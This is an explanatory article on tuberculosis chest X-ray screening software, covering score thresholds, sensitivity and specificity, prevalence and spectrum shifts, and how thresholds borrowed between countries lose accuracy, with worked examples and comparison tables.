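# Tuberculosis screening software across populations, and what its record shows about validating and monitoring general-purpose AI

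## What does tuberculosis screening software do, and what is a threshold?

Tuberculosis screening software analyses a chest X-ray and returns a number. A higher number means the image shows more of the kind of abnormality that tuberculosis causes in the lungs. The software is usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Health programmes use it mostly where radiologists are scarce, to decide who should give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Because programmes have used a handful of products on very different populations, there is an unusually detailed record of how AI systems tested in one place perform in another. People who evaluate general-purpose AI systems face a similar problem with much less evidence.

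The software is well past the pilot stage. In *A New Front Line*, Sands (2026) counted over 22 countries using AI-read X-rays with money from the Global Fund, which he directs and which finances tuberculosis programmes internationally. The Global Fund's *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025) reports that the fund spent more than US$193 million on the rollout between 2021 and 2025.

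### The disease, and the people nobody finds

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that spreads through the air. It can affect many organs, but the pulmonary form, in the lungs, is the one that passes between people and that an X-ray can show. Drugs cure most people who receive them. About 10.6 million people developed the disease in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that Smith (2026) reported in *WHO report*. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million people that year. The remaining 2.2 million or so either went undiagnosed or had a diagnosis that no authority recorded, and the estimate can't separate the two groups. Thirty countries account for 88% of cases, according to Shetty (2026) in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*.

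Many people with tuberculosis are missed because the usual route to a diagnosis starts with the patient and can fail at several steps. According to WHO's screening guideline (2021), the person must notice symptoms, take them seriously and reach a suitable clinic. A health worker there must then suspect tuberculosis, and the tests must be good enough to find it. Screening skips the first steps by seeking out people who have not come forward.

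The cheapest way to screen for tuberculosis is to ask about symptoms, but it works rather badly. WHO pooled dozens of studies of adults and adolescents, most of whom did not have the disease. Asking about a cough of two weeks or more identified 42% of those with confirmed tuberculosis. Asking about any of several symptoms (cough, coughing blood, fever, night sweats, weight loss) raised that to 71%, but also wrongly flagged 36% of healthy people. Looking for any abnormality on an X-ray identified 94% and wrongly flagged 11%. The X-ray thus found more cases with fewer false alarms than asking about any of these symptoms, which is rare in screening because finding more cases usually means wrongly flagging more healthy people.

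This is because tuberculosis can leave marks on the lungs before a person feels ill, or without the person ever reporting the listed symptoms. In India's national survey, more than 40% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis reported none of the typical symptoms, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026).

An X-ray cannot confirm tuberculosis, though, because old scars, pneumonia and other lung conditions can look much the same. Someone has to read each image, and people whose images look suspicious need a laboratory test. Trained readers are scarce in many of the places with the most tuberculosis, and according to WHO they disagree a good deal, both with each other and with their own earlier readings. Screening software addresses these problems by reading the images itself.

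### One person, one image, one score

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Tondo, a district of Manila. The project used CAD4TB, software from the Dutch company Delft Imaging that scores X-ray images from 0 to 100. A fifty-year-old man screened there in November 2022, for example, might have had an X-ray that the software scored 27.

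Staff compare the man's score of 27 with a threshold the project has chosen, initially 25. They send anyone who scores at or above the threshold for a confirmatory test. The man therefore coughs up a sputum sample, and the laboratory tests it with Xpert, a molecular test for the bacterium's DNA. If Xpert detects the DNA, he has a diagnosis and can start treatment.

Now suppose he comes a few weeks later, after the project has raised its threshold to 28 because the software was flagging more people for laboratory tests than planned. The same model gives the same image a score of 27, but this time he goes home without a test.

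The score ranks images by how much they look like tuberculosis, so an image that scores 60 looks more like tuberculosis than one that scores 27. A score of 27 does not mean a 27% chance of having the disease. That chance also depends on things the image does not contain, above all how common tuberculosis is among the people being screened.

### How to measure whether it works

To judge the software, researchers need a separate way of knowing who is really sick. They use a reference test, either Xpert or a sputum culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from the sample. Given that verdict for everyone, two numbers describe the software at a chosen threshold:

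- Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without tuberculosis whom it does not flag.

Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. At a threshold of zero, the software flags everybody, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%. A statement like "this product is 90% sensitive" therefore means little without the threshold and the specificity at that threshold.

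Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare products without picking a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is a fair summary of how well the software ranks images, but it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. If every score rose by ten points, the AUC would stay the same, but a clinic that kept its old threshold would flag many more people.

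A fourth number matters most to the laboratory: of the people flagged, how many are actually sick? Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence (the share of screened people who have the disease), then

share of flagged people who are sick = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

To illustrate the formula, suppose a programme screens 10,000 people with software that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 1% of them have tuberculosis, the software flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and misses 10. It also flags 30% of the 9,900 people without tuberculosis, which is 2,970. In total, 3,060 people go on to laboratory testing, and 90 of them, or 2.9%, have tuberculosis. The table repeats the calculation for other prevalences.

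| Prevalence | Sick people flagged | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged who are sick | Laboratory tests per sick person flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 2,985 | 3,030 | 1.5% | 67 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 2,970 | 3,060 | 2.9% | 34 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 2,850 | 3,300 | 13.6% | 7 |
| 15% | 1,350 | 150 | 2,550 | 3,900 | 34.6% | 3 |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Only the share of screened people who have tuberculosis changes, and that alone changes the laboratory's workload per case by a factor of more than twenty. When prevalence rises from 0.5% to 5%, the number of sick people rises tenfold, but the number flagged rises only from 3,030 to 3,300. A manager watching only the flag rate (the share of screened people whose score reaches the threshold) would barely notice the change.

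Real programmes fall in very different rows of this table. Eight months into the Tondo project, staff were sending 32.6% of people for testing and confirming tuberculosis with Xpert in 4.9% of everyone screened, which is close to the 5% row. In Delhi, a programme X-rayed 168,568 people in slum areas between July 2025 and March 2026, and software from the Indian company Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them, or 10.9%. The Pioneer reported that 16,866 of those flagged completed the molecular test and 877 had tuberculosis. The Delhi programme therefore X-rayed 192 people for each case found, compared with about 23 in Tondo.

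A flag rate of 10.9% is also far below the roughly 30% that a specificity of 70% would produce, so the Delhi programme must have had a specificity near 90%. How much sensitivity it gave up in exchange is unknown, because the programme offered the laboratory test only to people the software had flagged.

The table overstates the software's usefulness because it counts a sick person as found once the software flags them, although the sputum test that follows also misses some cases. In WHO's pooled studies, molecular tests used for screening caught 69% of cases. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* explains that the sensitivity of a two-step procedure depends on how much the two tests detect the same part of the disease, so simply multiplying 90% by 69% would be wrong. If the people with obvious X-ray changes also have plenty of bacteria in their sputum, the sputum test will miss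 fewer of the people the software flags.

### The clinic and the village

The same software does two jobs. In triage, people come to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of possible tuberculosis, and staff use the X-ray to decide who needs a tuberculosis test and who should be examined for something else. In community screening, a van or a camp X-rays whoever lives there, and most of those people feel fine. (Screening can happen inside a clinic too, for example among people who come for HIV care.)

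WHO gives three reasons for judging the software separately for triage and screening. The first, shown in the table, is that prevalence is typically 10–20% among triage patients and under 5% in screening, so a flagged person is more likely to have tuberculosis in triage.

The second is that people who have become ill enough to seek care tend to have more advanced tuberculosis, while a screening van meets more early disease, which leaves fainter marks on the image. A threshold that catches 90% of people with tuberculosis in a clinic may catch a smaller share in a village, even if the model, machine and staff are identical. WHO says the same accuracy may be unattainable in the second setting, or may require a different threshold. This problem is separate from prevalence and worse, because the threshold's sensitivity in the village can't be calculated from the clinic's figures and has to be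 measured there.

The third reason is ethical. A person who comes to a clinic feeling ill is owed an answer, so missing another lung disease on their X-ray is a different kind of failure from missing it in someone who never asked to be examined. In 2021 the WHO panel had no data on how well the software distinguished tuberculosis from other conditions.

### What WHO recommends

WHO first endorsed the software in 2021. Its guideline says programmes "may" use CAD in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage, in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, which in WHO's system means that it depends on local circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at WHO, describes the certainty of the evidence as "low to moderate". But the guideline,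 which is the authoritative source, rates it "low" for this recommendation.

The recommendation covers only pulmonary tuberculosis that a laboratory can confirm, and only ordinary front-on digital X-rays. It does not extend to children under 15, whose disease often looks different on an X-ray. It names no approved brands and applies to any product that performs no worse in outside testing than the three the panel reviewed. WHO approved individual products later, in 2025. A person the software flags still needs the laboratory test, because a score is not a diagnosis.

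The evidence behind all this came from three independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR. For each one, the evaluators set the threshold so that the software caught about 90% of confirmed cases, then looked at the specificity that resulted. WHO did not pool the results, and gave ranges across products and settings:

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
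| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The panel concluded that software and human readers differed little, and the overlap supports this. It also noted that the readers in these studies were probably better than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, so the comparison may understate the software's relative performance.

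In the table, the software's specificity varies much more between places than its sensitivity, because the evaluators chose thresholds that kept sensitivity within a narrow range. In a population with 1% prevalence, lowering specificity from 66% to 23% raises the number of people sent to the laboratory from about 3,460 to about 7,710 per 10,000 screened, while finding the same 90 cases. Both specificities are well below the 89% that the same guideline gives for X-ray screening in general. That figure comes from different studies of different people, and the panel warned that the way those studies selected and tested participants could have affected it.

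In 2014, WHO set minimum targets for a tuberculosis screening test of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the figures used in the worked example. None of the software results for screening reached both. WHO (2025) has since updated the targets, which now apply to any technology and define three types of test for different situations. For a high-sensitivity test, which only narrows down who goes on to the laboratory, *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage* gives the minimum as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. At 1% prevalence, this looser target allows 4,050 flags in 10,000 people, where the old one allowed 3,060.

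Targets of this kind describe what a test should achieve, but not which threshold score will achieve it. In its 2021 guideline, WHO reported that the evaluations had found substantial differences in accuracy between settings "even when using the same technology set to the same threshold", and called it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population.

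## Why can one threshold behave differently in two places?

The same product, at the same threshold, can perform differently from place to place for three main reasons. Tuberculosis can be more or less common, people's X-rays can look different, or the equipment can give the same kind of person a different score. A small example with invented scores shows why changing the threshold fully fixes some of these problems but barely helps with others.

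### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose the scores of people without tuberculosis ("healthy" for short) follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0, and those of people with tuberculosis follow one with a mean of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

Real scores are less regular than these bell curves. In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of the 52,835 people they screened scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*). The bell curves keep the arithmetic simple, and the main conclusion also holds for other shapes.

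Write t for the threshold and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Then:

sensitivity = Φ(2 − t)

specificity = Φ(t)

AUC = Φ(2 / √2)

The AUC formula works because the gap between a random sick person's score and a random healthy person's score also follows a normal curve, with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this gap is above zero.

The software has an AUC of 0.92, and at a threshold of 0.72 its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 76%. If 1% of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, the software flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 2,334 of the 9,900 who don't, so 3.7% of the people it flags have tuberculosis.

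### When the disease becomes more common

A prevalence shift changes how many people belong to each curve but not the curves' shape, so sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay the same. Only the share of flagged people who are sick changes, as in the earlier table of prevalences. It rises from 3.7% to 16.7% if prevalence rises from 1% to 5%. Even so, 0.72 may no longer be the best threshold, for reasons related to costs.

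### When every score moves

If prevalence stays at 1% but a new X-ray machine produces images that score 0.5 lower for everybody, the result is a score shift. The sick now average 1.5 and the healthy −0.5. At the old threshold, sensitivity falls to 78% and specificity rises to 89%, while the AUC stays at 0.92.

The share of flagged people who are sick rises from 3.7% to 6.6%. A manager who judged the new machine by its share of positive laboratory tests would think it was an improvement, even though the programme was missing 22 of every 100 sick people instead of 10. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 fixes the problem completely, because the software then flags exactly the people it would have flagged before.

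Something similar happens with real scanners. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find breast cancer on mammograms and chose a threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on one make of scanner. On three other makes, the AUC held up, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. On the worst of them, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect) was 0.30.

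The researchers then adjusted that scanner's scores until their distribution matched the original scanner's, without using data on who had cancer. The index rose to 0.65. On the other two scanners, the adjustment restored the balance but left the index about the same.

The scanner with the worst results was in Hungary and the original was in the UK, so both the women and the machines differed. But the team also sharpened images from the original scanner, as a manufacturer's update might, and that change alone upset the balance.

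Changing the software can have a similar effect to changing the machine. The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for tuberculosis programmes, warns that an X-ray score of 30 on one product does not indicate the same likelihood of tuberculosis as a score of 30 on another. Versions of a single product may differ too.

### When the people look different

In a spectrum shift, the machine and the model stay the same, but the sick or the healthy people look different. Suppose the sick people screened in a van have milder disease than those at the clinic, so their scores average 1.5 instead of 2. At a threshold of 0.72, sensitivity falls to 78%, as it did with the new machine. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 brings it back to 90%, as before. This time, though, specificity drops to 59%, because the healthy people's scores have not changed. The AUC is 0.86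 whatever the threshold.

Scores can also shift among healthy people. If many of them carry scars from old infections, their average score might rise to 0.5. Sensitivity would stay at 90%, but specificity would fall to 59%. Raising the threshold to 1.22 would bring specificity back to 76% but cut sensitivity to 78%, and no threshold would restore both original figures.

The table puts the cases side by side, with prevalence at 1% except in the second row.

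| What changed | Sensitivity at 0.72 | Specificity at 0.72 | AUC | Flagged per 10,000 | Share of flagged who are sick | Specificity once the threshold gives 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 2,424 | 3.7% | 76% |
| Prevalence rises to 5% | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 2,690 | 16.7% | 76% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 78% | 89% | 0.92 | 1,179 | 6.6% | 76% |
| The sick have milder disease | 78% | 76% | 0.86 | 2,412 | 3.2% | 59% |
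| The healthy have more scars | 90% | 59% | 0.86 | 4,178 | 2.2% | 59% |

If d is the gap between the two means, the specificity in the last column depends only on d. To catch 90% of the sick, the threshold has to sit 1.28 below their mean, which gives a specificity of Φ(d − 1.28). A new machine that moves both curves together leaves d at 2, so threshold recalibration (choosing a new threshold without changing the model) fully restores performance. Milder disease or more scars shrink d to 1.5, and recalibration can then only shift the loss between missed cases and false positives. At 90% sensitivity, specificity is then 59%, just under the 60% minimum that WHO now sets for a high-sensitivity screening test, so in this example a change in patients alone makes a product miss a target it had met.

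Doctors have known about spectrum shift in other tests for decades. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach biopsies, notes plentiful evidence that specificity depends on what other conditions people without the disease have. Sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, though researchers report examples of this less often.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate the problems by cause. A disease changes the anatomy, and a scanner turns the anatomy into an image. They argue that when the disease shows itself differently in the anatomy, correcting for this requires strong assumptions about what the difference is. When the scanner changes, established methods can make the images more alike. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) instead groups both under "conditional shift", meaning any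 change in what images look like for a given disease status. The definition is sound, but it isn't much help in choosing a threshold, because it combines a problem that a new threshold may solve with one that it can't.

Even if the cause is known, changing the threshold can't restore the earlier accuracy when the scores of the sick and the healthy overlap more than they used to. Suppose a failing detector adds random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of lowering all the scores equally. The AUC falls to 0.90, and a threshold that catches 90% of the sick now has a specificity of 69%. To do better, the programme needs a better image, a better model or some other information about the patient.

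### Why it is hard to tell which change has happened

A programme usually has the scores long before it learns who was sick, and the scores alone can mislead. In the example, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 5% lifts the flag rate from 24% to 27%. A machine that raised every score by 0.08 would cause the same increase with no extra disease.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the wrong remedy can do serious harm here. The mammography fix, for example, assumes that prevalence is roughly the same in both places, as its inventors point out. Suppose a programme moves the example's software from a village with 1% prevalence to a clinic with 15%, and adjusts the scores so that it still flags 24% of people. That has the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.08, and sensitivity drops to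 82% even though nothing was wrong with the scores.

The 2024 study offers a partial solution. Its method estimates the new prevalence from the scores, resamples the old images to match it, and then compares the resampled images with the new ones. If they still differ, something besides prevalence has changed. But the method does not distinguish a change in scanners from a change in the kinds of patient, so a manager could not use it to determine whether a new threshold was enough.

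The changes also tend to occur together. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease that is a matter of degree, like diabetes. A person counted as sick above a certain level, and the test measured each person's level with a small error. When they lowered the whole population's levels, fewer people were sick, and those who still were had levels closer to the cutoff, where mistakes are common. Sensitivity therefore fell along with prevalence, while specificity rose.

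They also give a hypothetical case of a family doctor who wants to know how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a bacterial infection, when 10% of his patients have one. One study compared hospital patients who had the infection with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Using those figures, he calculates a 78% chance of infection after a positive result. A study in the general population reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. He used the correct prevalence both times, but the first answer was wrong because the accuracy figures came from a different mix of people.

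A tuberculosis programme that takes its threshold from a clinic study and uses it in a village runs the same risk, and measured differences between sites suggest that the risk is real. The Stop TB Partnership's module calls this approach "set and forget". The approach assumes that the software will perform the same in both populations, which the module describes as unlikely.

### Where should the threshold go?

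So far the aim has been to keep sensitivity at 90%, which is a common target but not obviously the right one. The best threshold depends on prevalence, even when the curves don't change.

Take one person with a score of s. Before the X-ray, the odds that this person has tuberculosis are p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence that is 1 to 99. The X-ray multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the sick curve at s divided by the height of the healthy curve at s:

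odds after the X-ray = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

For the two curves in the example, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2s − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, where the curves cross, and grows as the score rises.

Now let W be the cost of a wasted test on a healthy person, and M the cost of missing a sick one. If the chance that this person is sick is q, testing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W and not testing has an expected cost of q × M. Testing is the better choice when q × M is at least (1 − q) × W, or in other words when the odds q / (1 − q) are at least W / M. Putting the two steps together, the programme should test whenever

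p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio ≥ W / M

In the example, this puts the best threshold at 1 + ½ ln[(W / M) × (1 − p) / p].

If a missed case is 49 times as bad as a wasted test, it is worth testing anyone with at least a 2% chance of disease. The best threshold then depends on prevalence, even when the model, the machine and the values are the same. At 1% prevalence it is 1.35, which catches 74% of the sick and sends about 950 of every 10,000 people to the laboratory. At 5% prevalence it is 0.53, which catches 93% and sends about 3,310.

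In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett state this old rule in terms of the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The slope of the curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there, so the best threshold is where the slope equals (W / M) × (1 − p) / p. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* combines the same rule with a pair of normal curves to choose cut-offs for liver stiffness.

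The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a missed case must be, compared with a wasted test, to justify a given target. A threshold of 0.72, with its 90% sensitivity, is the best choice at 1% prevalence only if missing a case is about 173 times as bad as wasting a test. At 5% prevalence the figure is 33. A fixed sensitivity target therefore implies that a missed case matters about five times as much in the village where tuberculosis is rarer, and it is hard to see why it should.

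Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the same complaint about choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's index, a popular method that looks neutral. This method implicitly sets M / W equal to (1 − p) / p, so a missed case counts as much as 99 wasted tests at 1% prevalence and 19 at 5%.

Blood tests for latent tuberculosis, in which the bacterium is present but dormant, show how large these effects can be. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) calculates what happens when a country switches to a test with 7 percentage points more sensitivity and 13 points less specificity. In the United States, where the paper puts prevalence at about 5%, each extra true positive comes with 38 extra false positives. In Ivory Coast, with prevalence at about 55%, it comes with 1.5. The calculation deliberately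 leaves out spectrum shift, so these differences are due to prevalence alone.

Laboratory capacity can also change the threshold. Provost and Fawcett show that if a laboratory can run only a fixed number of tests, the programme should use them on the best available cases, which here are the people with the highest scores. Suppose the site with 5% prevalence can run 1,500 tests per 10,000 people screened instead of the 3,310 it would otherwise run. The threshold has to rise from 0.53 to 1.19, and sensitivity falls from 93% to 79%. The lowest-scoring person tested now has a 7% chance of disease instead of 2%, so the shortage affects the threshold in the same way as a higher price per test.

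Fixing the number of tests also reverses the effect of prevalence. Higher prevalence then raises the threshold a little, because sick people take up more of the slots, whereas with a fixed price per test it lowers the threshold a lot. Filling the same 1,500 slots at 1% prevalence would take a threshold of 1.07.

In Uganda, Sung and colleagues applied the rule within a single population. For each age and sex group, they looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive on Xpert. That score was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women.

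Two of the mechanisms above appear in these numbers. Screening found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women, so a woman needs a higher score to reach the same chance of disease. Tuberculosis was about equally common in older and younger people, but 26% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, against 9% of the younger, probably because of other lung conditions and old, unrecognised tuberculosis. The older group's higher scores correspond to the example's healthy curve moving to the right. The 0.89 figure is uncertain because only seven women who scored between 0.8 and 0.89 tested positive.

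### A score is still not a probability

In this literature, "calibration" can mean choosing a threshold, but it can also mean that a model's outputs work as probabilities, so that among people given a 2% chance of disease, 2% have it. The software's scores don't work as probabilities. In the Ugandan data, among people with a valid Xpert result, 2.9% of those who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 were positive, compared with 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more.

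Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a threshold works as long as people above it have more than the chosen chance of disease and people below it have less, even if the scores are badly wrong as probabilities everywhere else. Good calibration, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee that software is useful. Software that gave everyone in a village with 1% prevalence a 1% chance of tuberculosis would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish people who have the disease from people who don't.

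Probabilities also become inaccurate when prevalence changes, even if the scores stay the same. In the example, a person who scores 0.72 has a 0.6% chance of tuberculosis at 1% prevalence and a 2.9% chance at 5%. To update the probability, one converts it to odds, divides by the old prevalence odds, multiplies by the new prevalence odds and converts the result back to a probability.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing prevalence on 30 medical imaging tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They resampled the test images to make some conditions up to ten times as common as others. As the imbalance grew, the models' probabilities became less accurate and cut-offs tuned on balanced data were no longer the best, but the AUC held steady. Correcting the probabilities for the new prevalence reduced the average penalty for errors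 by 25%.

Few researchers take this step. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 earlier publications using the same datasets mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, still describes prevalence shift as insufficiently addressed. The correction needs only an estimate of local prevalence, not local images with known diagnoses. But it assumes that the sick and the healthy each look the same as they did before, so it can't correct for milder disease or more scars. Godau and colleagues therefore still call for validation on data from the new site.

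## How badly does a borrowed threshold fail?

Thresholds that had missed at most 10% of people with tuberculosis in studies in Bangladesh and Vietnam missed between 17% and 36% when tested on South African X-rays. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) reported this test in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, as part of a comparison of 12 commercial products. Some of the gap comes from differences in how the researchers in the three countries chose their participants, so differences between the populations don't explain all of it.

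### Twelve products on the same images

The X-rays came from South Africa's 2017–2019 national tuberculosis survey, which screened 35,191 people with a chest X-ray and questions about symptoms. Survey staff asked for sputum only from the 9,066 who reported symptoms or whose X-ray a doctor found abnormal. From those with usable records, Qin and colleagues took all 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and a random sample of 516 without it. A person counted as having tuberculosis if either a culture or Xpert Ultra, a newer and more sensitive version of Xpert, was positive. The companies saw none of these images beforehand.

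The products differed in how well they ranked the images, with AUCs from 0.902 to below 0.8, but their thresholds differed much more.

| Product | AUC | Threshold closest to 90% sensitivity (0–1 scale) | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.902 | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| Nexus | 0.897 | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.865 | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| qXR | 0.878 | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61.3% |
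| Xvision | 0.861 | 0.11 | 58.6% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 0.03 | 55.7% |
| InferRead | 0.84–0.86 | 0.26 | 54.9% |
| Genki | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02 | 54.5% |
| TiSepX-TB | under 0.8 | 0.18 | 48.0% |
| XrayAME | under 0.8 | 0.02 | 36.9% |
| RADIFY | under 0.8 | 0.02 | 32.5% |

(On CAD4TB's own scale, the threshold was 3. RADIFY got no closer to the target than 82.6% sensitivity.)

Lunit and Nexus are almost equally accurate, but Lunit needs a threshold of 0.07 and Nexus needs 0.48. Some manufacturers recommend the midpoint of the scale, 0.5. At that threshold, Nexus caught 89% of the people with tuberculosis, JF CXR-2 86%, qXR 81% and Lunit 80%. ChestEye and XrayAME caught fewer than half, because their median scores for people with tuberculosis were only 0.46 and 0.45.

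The right threshold also varied between groups of patients within the same survey. To catch 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 among people who had never had tuberculosis before and 0.34 among people who had. Even with separate thresholds, its specificity was only 33% in the second group, against 66% in the first. Of the 12 products, all but RADIFY ranked images less well in people aged 55 or over than in people under 35.

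The products generally had lower AUCs in people with HIV too, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that HIV has no effect on AUC, because only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV, and the HIV status of another 43 was unknown.

### Thresholds from Dhaka and Ho Chi Minh City

The borrowed thresholds came from two earlier evaluations. *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) studied 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Of these, 98.4% had symptoms, and everyone had an Xpert test whatever their X-ray showed.

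Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, used X-rays of 1,032 people from mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. About 72% of them were 55 or older, a third had had tuberculosis before, and two people had HIV. A doctor with over 30 years' experience reread the images and caught 95.5% of the 133 people with a positive Xpert result. The researchers then set each product's threshold so that the product caught the same share.

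The table shows what happened when Qin and colleagues applied these thresholds in South Africa. The software versions are the same in each pair.

| Product | Source of the threshold | Borrowed threshold | Sensitivity at the source | Sensitivity in South Africa | Cases missed per 100: source, then South Africa | Threshold for 90% sensitivity in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | Dhaka | 50 | 90% | 64% | 10, then 36 | 3 |
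| CAD4TB | Ho Chi Minh City | 46 | 95.5% | 66% | 5, then 34 | 3 |
| InferRead | Ho Chi Minh City | 0.538 | 95.5% | 76% | 5, then 24 | 0.26 |
| qXR | Ho Chi Minh City | 0.441 | 95.5% | 83% | 5, then 17 | 0.18 |

The original Vietnamese threshold for CAD4TB was 46.7, so an exact transfer might have done slightly worse than 66%.

CAD4TB distinguished sick people from healthy people about equally well in Ho Chi Minh City and South Africa. Its AUC was 0.82 in Ho Chi Minh City and slightly higher in South Africa. In Ho Chi Minh City, a threshold of 64.7 gave 82% sensitivity and 66% specificity. In South Africa, a threshold of 12 gave 81% sensitivity and 71% specificity. A South African programme could therefore get about the same performance as the Vietnamese one, but only by using a threshold less than a fifth as high.

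A badly chosen threshold does more harm with some products than with others. A quarter of the South Africans with tuberculosis scored below 27 out of 100 on CAD4TB, while a quarter scored below 0.66 out of 1 on qXR. Because qXR scores most people with tuberculosis near the top of its scale, raising the threshold within the middle of the scale misses few additional cases. CAD4TB spreads their scores out, so any increase misses some. Two products with the same AUC can differ in this way, and I think buyers often neglect to ask about it.

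The harm done by a wrong threshold depends on how much a missed case matters. Qin and colleagues modelled 9,000 people with a prevalence of 2%, or 180 people with tuberculosis. At a threshold of 3, CAD4TB would miss 18 of them and flag about 4,070 people for a laboratory test. At 50, it would miss 65. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) found a specificity of 89.7% at a threshold of 50, in data that include the same survey. If that specificity held in the modelled population, the software would flag about 1,020 people.

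Using a threshold of 3 instead of 50 finds 47 more cases for about 3,000 more tests, or 65 tests per extra case. Under the rule from the previous section, a programme that counts a missed case as 49 wasted tests would prefer 50 to 3, and would probably do better with something in between. So a borrowed threshold can be defensible. But a manager who took 50 from the Dhaka study expecting to miss one case in ten would miss more than one in three without having chosen that rate.

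### One product, five thresholds

CAD4TB version 7 has the most published thresholds for 90% sensitivity. Besides the 3 and the 50, published values include 5 from Scott and colleagues, 9 from an analysis of Lesotho's national survey that they cite, and 21 from Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*.

These numbers look further apart than they are, because the scale has no natural unit. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 may miss many more sick people or hardly any more. The last column therefore gives the sensitivity each threshold would have in the South African data of Scott and colleagues. The values for 9 and 21 are interpolated between the thresholds they reported.

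| Threshold | Place | People tested | Source | Sensitivity in South African community data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | South Africa, national survey | 774 people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, 258 of them with tuberculosis | Qin and colleagues | over 90% |
| 5 | South Africa, five community studies | 1,439 people, 501 of them with tuberculosis | Scott and colleagues | 90% |
| 9 | Lesotho, national survey | Survey participants, with estimates for those who had no laboratory test | cited by Scott and colleagues | about 86% |
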